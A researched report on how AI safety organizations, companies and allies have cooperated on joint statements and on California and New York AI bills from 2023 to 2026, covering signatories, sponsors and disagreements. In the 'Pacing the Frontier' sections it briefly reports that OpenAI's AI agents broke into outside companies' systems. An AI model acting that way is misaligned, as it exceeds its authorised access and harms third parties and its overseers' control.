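# Joint statements and bill coalitions among AI safety organizations since 2023

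## Which groups are involved, and what divides them?

AI safety organizations are non-profits whose main stated purpose is to reduce severe or catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction. They disagree about how to do this. Some work with the companies that build the most capable systems, some want governments to regulate those companies, and some want development to stop. Despite these differences, they have signed many of the same statements and supported many of the same bills since 2023.

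Most of the joint campaigns took place in the United States. In 2023, researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In 2024, a coalition helped pass SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, in the California legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025, he signed a narrower bill, SB 53, and New York followed with the RAISE Act. Both laws require large AI companies to submit safety plans. Meanwhile, Congress considered a moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws, until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Since then, the dispute has been over what federal rules should contain and how much state law they should override.

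The groups seek influence through inside strategies, which rely on cooperation with companies, officials and legislators, and outside strategies, which rely on public pressure, protest or open opposition to companies. How much a group wants to change does not determine which strategy it uses. ControlAI, for example, wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, but it spends much of its effort briefing lawmakers privately.

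### The safety organizations

American tax law limits how much some of these groups can lobby for a bill. A 501(c)(3) is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but it may lobby only as a limited part of its work and may not support or oppose candidates. A 501(c)(4) is an advocacy group that may lobby without limit for its cause and take some part in elections, but its donors get no charitable deduction. It can also give money to super PACs, which are committees that may spend without limit on campaign advertising. Super PACs must disclose their donors, but Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* points out that the original donor can stay hidden when money arrives through a 501(c)(4).

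The Center for AI Safety is a 501(c)(3) charity (Center for AI Safety, 2025) with a 501(c)(4) sister organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The charity's *About us* page says its mission is "to reduce societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence". It conducts technical research, trains researchers, lends computing power to about 20 laboratories and advises policymakers and industry leaders. Cause IQ's database entry, *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, dates the Action Fund's formation to 2023. The Action Fund frames its work in terms of national security, and its priorities include American chip manufacturing, the security of computing hardware and the prevention of malicious use.

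The Future of Life Institute is older and has a wider remit. Its board members founded it in May 2014 and launched it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to the institute's *Our history*. Its *Our mission* describes the goal as steering powerful technology away from "extreme large-scale risks", including nuclear war and AI. The institute lobbies, educates the public and funds research.

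Sneha Revanur founded Encode, originally called Encode Justice, in July 2020 while she was in high school, according to Encode. The Christian Science Monitor's *'An uprising'* traced the group to a successful campaign against a California plan to set prisoners' bail terms by algorithm, a system that critics considered racially biased. Its focus on catastrophic risk came later. Encode began as a network of student volunteers and now employs lawyers and policy staff who work on state and federal bills. Two of them, Nathan Calvin and Brian McGrail, came from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and Encode's California policy director, Seve Christian, had been the lead legislative staffer for SB 53.

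Brad Carson, a former congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded Americans for Responsible Innovation in late 2023 as a 501(c)(4). It fits the definition of an AI safety organization only loosely. Its *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* lists current harms and national security alongside emerging risks, and describes the group's mission as helping policymakers protect the public while fostering innovation. The group takes no money from for-profit corporations. It usually works directly with policymakers. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, for example, Carson (2026) urged a Senate committee not to repeat the mistakes of Section 230 with AI. Section 230 is the thirty-year-old law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

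Two smaller groups also concentrate on legislation. According to his *About Me* (2025), Nick Beckstead had recently founded the Secure AI Project after serving as policy lead at the Center for AI Safety. The project later sponsored SB 53. In *Our Priorities*, the Alliance for Secure AI commits to organizing support for bipartisan policy, starting with baseline standards for testing advanced models before and after release.

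PauseAI, ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want more than standards. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, and its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. Protests in thirteen countries followed in May 2024. The international organization has been a Dutch foundation with charitable status since 13 February 2024, according to its *Legal Information*. National bodies such as PauseAI US run their own campaigns.

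ControlAI was founded in 2023, according to Built In's *ControlAI*. It is a non-profit company in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, and its *About Us* page lists draft bills, videos and advertising campaigns among its products. ControlAI says it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff on extinction risk since mid-2025. A governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has worked out what a halt might require in international law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would stop dangerous advances in capability while leaving people free to use current, safe applications.

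### Partners with other purposes

These groups have rarely acted alone. Economic Security Project, a progressive non-profit concerned with how economic gains are shared, joined the California campaigns through its political affiliates. It had its own aim, a public computing cluster called CalCompute that would let academics and others train AI models without depending on large companies. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose account of SB 1047 draws on anonymous supporters of the bill, CalCompute was added to the bill because somebody made a deal to combine two wish lists.

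Parents' and children's groups had campaigned over social media before they turned to AI. Common Sense Media, ParentsTogether Action and Mothers Against Media Addiction all signed Encode's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025), which compared the bill to the protections that legislators had failed to enact when social media first appeared. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047. Its letter to the governor focused on AI that copies performers' voices and takes their jobs, although Astral Codex Ten found more specific interest in existential risk in a later open letter. Demand Progress Action, a progressive advocacy group, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies both joined a letter on federal law in September 2026.

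Revanur told Qureshi (2026), an interviewer for the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, that such allies were "extremely strange bedfellows" with very different ultimate goals. She credited them with holding off preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, and said many would not have found one another without active coordination. She has an interest in that conclusion, since coordination is much of what Encode does.

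### Why AI companies change sides

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable and costly models, have been both allies and opponents in these efforts. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement, but a year later their companies divided over SB 1047. According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, Elon Musk's xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to support it after the bill's supporters took its comments into account.

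Companies' positions depend partly on what a text would require of them. The 2023 statement required nothing of the companies that signed it. SB 53 required more, but Senator Scott Wiener's office said when it presented the bill that it would write into law the safety commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily, and so "establish a level playing field". A company that already tests its models and publishes its safety plans loses little from such a law and may gain if its rivals have to do the same. This reasoning explains why companies could accept SB 53 better than it explains the split over SB 1047, where firms with similar voluntary commitments took opposite sides.

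A group's relations with one company can also turn hostile while its relations with another improve. Encode filed a brief against OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit business, and in 2025 OpenAI issued a subpoena that a sheriff's deputy delivered to Calvin at home during dinner. Revanur then had to decide how forcefully to respond to a company with which she expected to negotiate for years. Industry donors put $125 million into Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes AI regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes as a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for stronger oversight and has ties to three political committees.

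### The disagreements

The Secure AI Project and PauseAI differ over what a law should do. In a press release that Encode issued in July 2025, Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, defended SB 53 by pointing to a growing consensus on "the importance of transparency into the safety practices of the largest AI developers". This approach lets companies keep building while they tell the public how they manage the danger. PauseAI's stated goal is "pausing frontier AI development until we can prove it's safe", which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to resume. ControlAI makes a narrower demand, which is to prohibit superintelligence but let work on more limited AI continue.

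If superintelligence itself is the danger, publishing a safety plan does not remove it. Revanur partly concedes this. She told Qureshi that many companies were already writing such plans and that the main value of the California and New York laws is that they build up regulators in wealthy states, who could act quickly if Congress does not. She also expects each law to make the next one easier. Illinois, for example, later required outside audits, which California had not. The disagreement is therefore partly about how soon dangerous systems will arrive, since gradual legislation is a reasonable plan only if they are many years away. Revanur herself speaks of "working against the clock".

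The groups also differ on how to deal with AI companies. The Center for AI Safety lists "advising industry leaders on structures and practices to prioritize AI safety" as one of its activities. PauseAI describes its protest outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025 as "holding them accountable for breaking their safety commitments". They differ just as much on the pace of research. *Joining the ASAP Coalition* announces the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's support for an initiative by two senators to make American science ten times faster by 2030, partly through investment in AI and computing power. The initiative covers science in general, and a group could support it and still want limits on the most dangerous models, but PauseAI seems very unlikely to join.

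Although the Center advises companies, its Action Fund has opposed them over legislation. The fund signed the September 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), in which the signatories told the Senate that AI laboratories "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety".

The third dispute, over catastrophic risk and present harms, divides safety organizations from many of their partners. ControlAI explains its focus by writing, "Humanity's extinction is possible." When Newsom signed SB 53, Teri Olle of Economic Security Project California spoke instead about power and money. She said in an Economic Security Project statement that until that day, "Big Tech execs have had full control of AI", with no need to consider benefits beyond their own profits or growth. Both groups wanted the bill and could support it without agreeing on the reasons.

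After the veto of SB 1047, the policy writer Dean Ball warned safety advocates against allying with unions and campaigners against disinformation. He argued that the actors who had supported the bill disliked AI, that some of them dismissed catastrophic risk, and that such alliances would turn the safety movement into the anti-technology cause its critics already took it for. Astral Codex Ten came closer to the opposite view. It argued that socialists had long suspected people who worried about extinction of doing publicity for the industry, and that the fight over SB 1047 gave them evidence that these people would oppose large technology companies. Revanur told Qureshi that Encode keeps "very clear internal bright lines" so that its aims do not shrink to whatever every ally can accept.

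### Statements, letters and bill sponsorship

Cooperation ranges from signing a statement to spending a year on one bill. A joint statement demands the least, because the people or organizations that sign it commit only to its words. In the Center for AI Safety's 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and listed that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement mentions no law, company or deadline, so the head of a company and an advocate of a pause could both sign without changing their plans. They mainly risked their reputations among colleagues who thought talk of extinction foolish.

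One or two organizations usually draft a coalition letter to lawmakers, and many others sign it. MacKenzie reported in *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* that Americans for Responsible Innovation helped organize over 130 advocacy groups and, separately, 260 state legislators during the fight over the moratorium. Signing takes little staff time, but it publicly ties an organization to specific demands and to the other signers. It can also count as lobbying, which a charity has to keep within limits. That is one reason to sign through an advocacy arm, and the signers of the September 2026 letter include the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Demand Progress Action and Economic Security Project Action.

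Sponsoring a bill demands the most from an organization. In California, a sponsor is an outside organization that helps draft a bill and campaigns for it, while the legislator who introduces it is the author. The Center for AI Safety, Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action sponsored SB 1047. SB 53 had the same sponsors, except that the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety. A sponsor pays for staff, lobbying and months of negotiation, and then has to defend a bill that legislators have altered. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and dropped the public disclosure of risk assessments for models that companies use only internally. An organization that had only signed a letter could have withdrawn over any of these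 changes and lost far less than a sponsor would.

### Three explanations, and the groups that stayed away

This report tests three explanations of the cooperation:

- **Common threats:** groups that otherwise disagree join forces when one opponent or one proposal endangers something each of them wants.
- **Brokers:** people or organizations with ties to several groups that lack ties to one another bring those groups into joint action.
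- **A shared funder base:** donors and foundations that support several of the groups make it more likely that those groups will work together.

Groups that declined to join are a harder test of the three explanations than successful campaigns are. The successful campaigns support all three, since the moratorium threatened many groups at once, somebody organized every letter, and some of the signatories share donors. But if a common threat is enough to produce cooperation, then any group that faced the threat and didn't join needs explaining, as does any group that had the right contacts or the right donors and didn't join.

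Twenty organizations signed the letter of September 2026, which asked the Senate for mandatory safety standards set by government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal floor, meaning a national minimum that leaves states free to require more. PauseAI and ControlAI did not sign, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute signed as an individual. Seeking a halt did not rule out signing, though. Humans in Control (2026), a grassroots organization that Vael Gates founded in January 2026, signed even though its ultimate goal is an international agreement "to not build AI we cannot control". The drafters had made this easier by describing their demands as a minimum, which a group can endorse while wanting much more.

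A group's name may be missing from a statement because the organizers did not ask it to sign or because it had no time to approve the text. A refusal with stated reasons is therefore stronger evidence of disagreement than an absence. Cases where a group signed only after the wording changed are even more informative, because the changes show what the group had objected to.

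## Why did rivals sign the 2023 extinction statement but not every later one?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months. The letter divided many of the people who signed the extinction statement two months later. Several of them had not signed the letter, and some of those had publicly explained their objections to it.

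### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories "to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the same month. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The letter also listed longer-term measures, such as new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters and liability for harm that AI causes.

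The letter had over 1,100 signatures on 29 March (Kahn 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*), and the institute's page later showed 31,810. The signers included Musk, Wozniak, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and three DeepMind researchers, according to The Decoder. No executives of the major AI companies signed (Los Angeles Times 2023, *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology*). Some early signatures were fake, including those of Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. The institute then began to verify new signatories, PC Gamer reported in *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

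Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April that the pause letter "lacked technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Dixit, 2023, *'Lacked technical nuance'*). He also denied an earlier version's claim that OpenAI was then training GPT-5. He objected to the remedy, but he had already accepted the danger. In a February blog post, he had written that OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential" (quoted in Axios, 2023, *AI's great "pause" debate*).

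Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign the letter calling for a six-month moratorium because he thought it was "asking for too little to solve it". He wrote in TIME that the moratorium would be better than none and that he respected the people who had signed. But he expected that building a superhumanly intelligent AI under current conditions would kill everyone on Earth, and he thought learning to build one safely could easily take thirty years. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and for states to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Most signers could treat the letter as a step in the right direction, but Yudkowsky thought people hearing about the danger for the first time deserved to know how bad it was, and that a text offering six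 months as the answer would mislead them.

Other critics thought the letter was about the wrong problem. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's co-authors, objected that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She also told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*), "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." She and her co-authors Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major then published a joint reply through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

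DAIR (2023) agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but called the rest "fearmongering and AI hype". DAIR wanted binding rules that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do, so its objection was not that the letter demanded too much.

### One sentence in May

David Krueger, a machine learning professor, had the idea for the extinction statement. He later told Canadian parliamentarians, "I initiated a statement", and said that for most of his career extinction risk had been a taboo subject, which researchers feared would damage their careers if they discussed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* credits the Center with writing the text. Both accounts can be true if Krueger proposed a statement and the Center drafted and hosted it.

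The signatories called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, kept the text short to unite experts who disagreed about particular dangers or remedies. "We didn't want to push for a very large menu of 30 potential interventions," he told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. He also told Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, that in a longer statement "people might object to small details".

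The organizers first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI. Employees at several of the major laboratories then signed it, according to Roose. The organizers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). This reduced the risk of false names like those that had embarrassed the Future of Life Institute.

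More than 350 people had signed when the Center published the statement on 30 May. They included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who were competing to build the same technology. Hinton also signed, though he had not signed the pause letter in March, when he still worked for Google and was avoiding public criticism of any company. Bengio and Russell signed both. The Center's list also includes Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, two leaders of the institute behind the pause letter, and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against the harms of social media. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben, professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia also signed.

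Musk and Wozniak, the best-known signers of the March letter, had not signed the extinction statement when it launched, and neither had Meta's leaders. LeCun's absence stood out because he had shared the 2018 Turing Award, a leading prize in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio, who both signed. Two Meta employees are on the Center's longer list, so the company's staff were not unanimous.

People signed the 2023 extinction statement as individuals. The list gives their employers, but Sam Altman's signature did not commit OpenAI to anything. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the one-sentence statement did not specify the dangers, how to reduce them or who should do so.

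Altman's change of position is the clearest evidence that the extinction statement's lack of a policy demand helped it attract signatures. He had complained that the pause letter lacked nuance, but then signed a 22-word statement with even less, so that cannot have been his only objection. The statement did not ask for a pause, so OpenAI could go on training models as before.

### Making private worries public

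In a short preamble, the Center wrote that experts could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant "to create common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on.

Suppose ten experts are each privately worried about extinction, but each will speak publicly only if sure that five others will. Nobody speaks first, so each expert sees nine silent colleagues and may conclude that few others are worried. An anonymous poll could correct that belief, but the experts might still stay silent, because knowing that the other nine are worried doesn't assure an expert that five of them will speak.

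An organizer can end the wait by privately asking each expert to sign on condition that five others do too. Once six have agreed, the condition is met for all of them, and the organizer can publish their names together. The remaining four can then see that it is safe to add theirs. Starting with someone who will sign without any assurance also helps. Hinton may have been such a person in 2023, since he had just left Google to speak freely, though Roose does not report whether his name persuaded anyone else.

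Hendrycks similarly told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private, and that people in the field wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". This fits Krueger's account of frightened researchers but is a poor description of Altman, who had written about existential risk in February and had told a Senate subcommittee in May that if the technology went wrong, it could "go quite wrong". Common knowledge probably did more for employees and academics than for company heads, who already had public platforms and had discussed regulation with President Biden that month.

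### Objections to the extinction statement

Many critics thought the statement was useful publicity for the companies. Brian Merchant, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI was good marketing for someone like Altman. In May, Meyer said he thought the lack of detail had attracted Altman and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, because the statement exaggerated the power of their technology without limiting what they could do next. This plausibly explains why company heads signed, but not why hundreds of others with no chatbot to sell did, including Bengio and Hinton, who had left his job at Google to speak about the danger.

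Others feared regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the rules meant to restrain them. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz noted that the Center's funding was opaque and speculated that the campaign might be linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times compared this with Facebook, which had asked for regulation and then gained a say when lawmakers wrote it. The Center did not immediately answer the newspaper's question about its donors. Altman's behavior gave critics some support, since he favored licenses for makers of large models but had threatened to withdraw OpenAI from Europe over the European Union's planned AI law, before partly retracting the threat. None of this shows that the companies had steered the statement, which proposed no policy and so gave them no particular rule to shape.

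The complaint about present harms returned when Bender wrote on Twitter that people should worry about what corporations were already doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer in the Terminator films. The Center answered that extinction was one risk among several and that some remedies would address both sides' concerns. It used its newsletter to support a proposal from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, to make developers legally liable for harm. Such a rule could cover both copyright infringement and chemical weapons. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice published a joint letter on AI licensing that addressed both present harms and emerging threats. McKibben had his own reason to fear a distraction, since AI might draw attention away from the climate. He told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate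 warnings 35 years earlier, and that he hoped people might deal with one such problem in time.

Hendrycks acknowledged that the statement contained no policy and said he hoped it would inspire "additional thought on policies that could actually reduce these risks". Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared it and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". But the signers had agreed only that the problem deserved priority, and the organizers of later texts had to find out what else the same people would endorse.

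### The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much stronger demand. Signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The institute defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

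AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signers at launch, while People Matters cited an NBC count of over 800. The Future of Life Institute then opened the statement to the public and reported more than 15,000 signatures the same day. Its website later showed 134,015.

Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again. Wozniak, who had signed the pause letter but not the extinction statement at launch, joined them. Other signatories came from well outside AI. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. Prince Harry, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope on AI also signed.

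Hardin's announcement named no head of a frontier developer. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had been the most prominent company signers in 2023, so the institute would have had good reason to name them if they had signed again. Their absence from the announcement does not show that they refused or reveal their reasons. They did have an obvious reason not to sign, because a prohibition would have stopped companies from building what several of them had made their goal. The 2023 statement had not required their companies to change anything.

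The signers did not agree on how much they were demanding. Russell said the text was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called it a superintelligence moratorium in a heading. Both readings have some basis, since the text calls for a prohibition on development but also states when the prohibition would end. It does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how governments would measure public support. People could therefore sign whether they expected the conditions to be met soon or never.

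### "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026

Technology workers inside the companies published the next prominent text, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, all of them employees of companies building frontier models. Willison (2026) gave a later total of 1,324.

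The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down yet. They worried that AI systems might soon do much of the research needed to build their successors, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time".

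Amodei and several of Anthropic's co-founders signed. OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind safety and alignment lead Anca Dragan, and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao also signed. No Meta leader had signed the 2023 statement when it launched. Dean Ball, who had warned safety advocates about their allies after the veto of SB 1047, signed as an OpenAI employee. He said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one "would be negligent".

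The companies themselves went further than they had in 2023, in statements separate from the employees' signatures. Anthropic publicly supported the petition, and OpenAI said that development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would have to pace it.

Staff support varied by company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced a count from the first evening in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, on thezvi. Anthropic had 546 signers, or 9.8% of its employees listed on LinkedIn, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. About 96% of the three companies' staff had not signed, although many may not yet have seen the letter. Mowshowitz considered xAI, Musk's company, the one conspicuous absentee but gave no reason for its absence.

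Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off cooperating. An AI company that slows down alone may lose ground to less cautious rivals. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that companies therefore wanted a neutral party, backed by government, to verify any slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. This helps explain why a company could endorse the letter and keep training models in the meantime.

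The strongest recorded criticism came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wanted the letter to go further. He welcomed it as progress but said it was "softpedaling". He disliked the word "pace" and thought the signers should have asked for the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Soares did not work for a frontier developer, so his criticism was not a refusal to sign. Mowshowitz agreed with him about the danger but thought many of the signers would not have signed a letter that used the word "stop".

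### Do stronger demands lose signers?

Organizers commonly believe that the more a statement asks for, the fewer people will sign it. The four texts can be used to test this.

| Text | What signers asked for | Number of signers | Leaders of frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training the largest models | Over 1,100 on 29 March, later 31,810 | No executives of the major companies |
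| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Global priority for the risk, with no policy | Over 350 at launch | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei |
| Superintelligence Statement, October 2025 | A prohibition until two conditions are met | Over 700 at launch, later 134,015 | None named in the announcement |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Government support for tools to slow development | 1,134 on the first day, later 1,324 | Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta |

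The signature totals mostly reflect who could sign. The Future of Life Institute invited the public to sign its call for a prohibition, which attracted by far the most names. The Center for AI Safety recruited experts and public figures for its one-sentence statement, which proposed no policy and had the fewest names at launch. "Pacing the Frontier" was for company employees. Judged by the totals alone, the belief that milder statements attract more support is wrong, but a petition open to everyone can collect thousands of signatures without winning over the people whose support would be most surprising.

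Whether leaders of frontier developers signed is a better test, because the organizers of all four texts had reason to want their signatures. These leaders signed the 2023 statement and the 2026 letter, but not the pause letter or the announcement of the prohibition. This pattern supports the belief, but comparing the two texts they signed weakens that support. In the 2026 letter, employees named a specific danger, asked a particular government to act and raised the possibility of slowing the whole industry. Their demand was clearly stronger than the one in 2023, yet two companies endorsed it and Meta's chief scientist signed it.

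The two successful texts required little of the companies when they appeared. Altman and Amodei could sign in 2023 without changing any plan, and in 2026 the work of building tools fell to governments and other experts. The pause letter would have stopped large training runs at once, and the prohibition would have ruled out a product that companies were trying to build. The immediate burden of a demand explains these signers' choices better than its ambition does. But by 2026 AI systems were also far more capable, and OpenAI's agents had just broken into other companies' systems, so some people may have signed a text that they would have rejected three years earlier.

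Comments by and about the signers also suggest that a stronger letter would have lost some of them in 2026. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had spoken to many of the signers and told Nolan, "they don't want a pause". One OpenAI employee who signed wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping". But another, Leo Gao, wrote that to survive "we must coordinate to slow down", and a third, Micah Carroll, thought that an indefinite ban on AI development might become urgent. All three could support the letter because it asked for the means to slow down and left open whether anyone should use them.

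Weak demands can also lose signatories. Yudkowsky turned down the pause letter because it asked for too little, and a shorter pause would not have persuaded the Stochastic Parrots authors to sign. Softening a text to win over a company head may lose someone who wants a complete halt, and it does little to win over a critic who wants to address a different issue.

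## Who backed California's SB 1047, and why did the coalition lose?

SB 1047 would have placed legal duties on the companies whose heads had signed the extinction statement. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in early 2024. Safety organizations, unions, actors and prominent AI researchers supported it in the months before Newsom vetoed it.

### What the bill required

SB 1047 applied only to very large models. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that April, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and others that performed about as well. Wiener believed the largest existing models had used about a tenth of that much computation. A later version covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train.

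Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down completely, according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. The developer also had to test whether the model could help someone cause a catastrophe, and add safeguards if it could. Employees could report violations to the state's attorney general without being fired for it. The state would also plan CalCompute, the public computing cluster that Economic Security Project wanted.

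Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, set out when a developer would owe damages under the final text. Four things had to be true:

- The model caused or materially enabled mass casualties or $500 million in damage, for example through a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.
- It exceeded both the computing and the cost thresholds.
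- The same harm would not have been possible with a search engine, a weaker model or public information.
- The developer had failed to take reasonable care.

Suppose a company spent $200 million training a model above the computing threshold, and criminals used it to shut down a power grid and cause $600 million in damage. The company would owe nothing under these rules if it had tested and guarded the model with reasonable care, or if the criminals could have found the same help through a search engine.

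### The senator and his three sponsors

Wiener attended gatherings in San Francisco in 2023 where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the future of AI. Three groups then sponsored his bill and supplied much of its detail: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, an affiliate of Economic Security Project.

The three sponsors gave the Judiciary Committee different reasons for supporting the bill. The Center for AI Safety warned of catastrophe, quoting its own statement on extinction risk and a warning from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that it was no longer obvious that the next models would be unable to copy themselves or cause catastrophic harm. Encode Justice stressed that the bill was moderate, because leading companies already followed many of the practices it required and smaller start-ups would have no new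 duties. Economic Security California Action focused on market power, objecting that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled the cloud computing and large models that smaller firms needed, and could give favored customers better prices.

The March version of the bill addressed that last complaint by requiring cloud providers and developers of covered models to publish uniform prices and barring them from discriminating unlawfully between customers. These rules and CalCompute do little to stop anyone from building a weapon with AI, so they look like Economic Security California Action's share of the deal that the bill's supporters later described.

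The safety groups could easily accept CalCompute, the bill's proposed public computing cluster, because its official purposes included research into the safe deployment of large models and it didn't weaken the safety rules. Even the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed the bill, praised CalCompute. The Future of Life Institute, however, saw a danger in letting the state accept private donations for the cluster, because the likely donors were the companies the bill was meant to regulate.

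The sponsors also differed in how they talked about those companies. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, which Senator Scott Wiener's office published after the Assembly vote in August, included statements from all three. Dan Hendrycks and Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety talked about preventing critical harm while encouraging innovation. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, said it was "long past due that we hold Big Tech accountable".

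The safety groups had their own quarrel with large companies, so this language was not simply a concession to a progressive ally. The Future of Life Institute had already told the Judiciary Committee that "Big Tech companies should not be grading their own homework". In September the campaign's appeal to social media creators, *Help spread the word!*, blamed Big Tech for pressing Newsom to veto the bill. By then Google, Meta and OpenAI had all written letters against SB 1047.

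Calvin told KQED that people could support the bill without believing in an AI that "wakes up and kills everyone" (*California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*). He said they could worry instead about hackers or foreign states using AI to disable critical infrastructure.

### How support widened

In April 2024 the Judiciary Committee listed 38 supporters of SB 1047 besides its sponsors. Most were AI safety groups, research organizations, technology start-ups and investors. The few exceptions included a regional ironworkers' council and the California network of Indivisible, a progressive campaign group. The list contained no actors' union, women's organization or parents' group.

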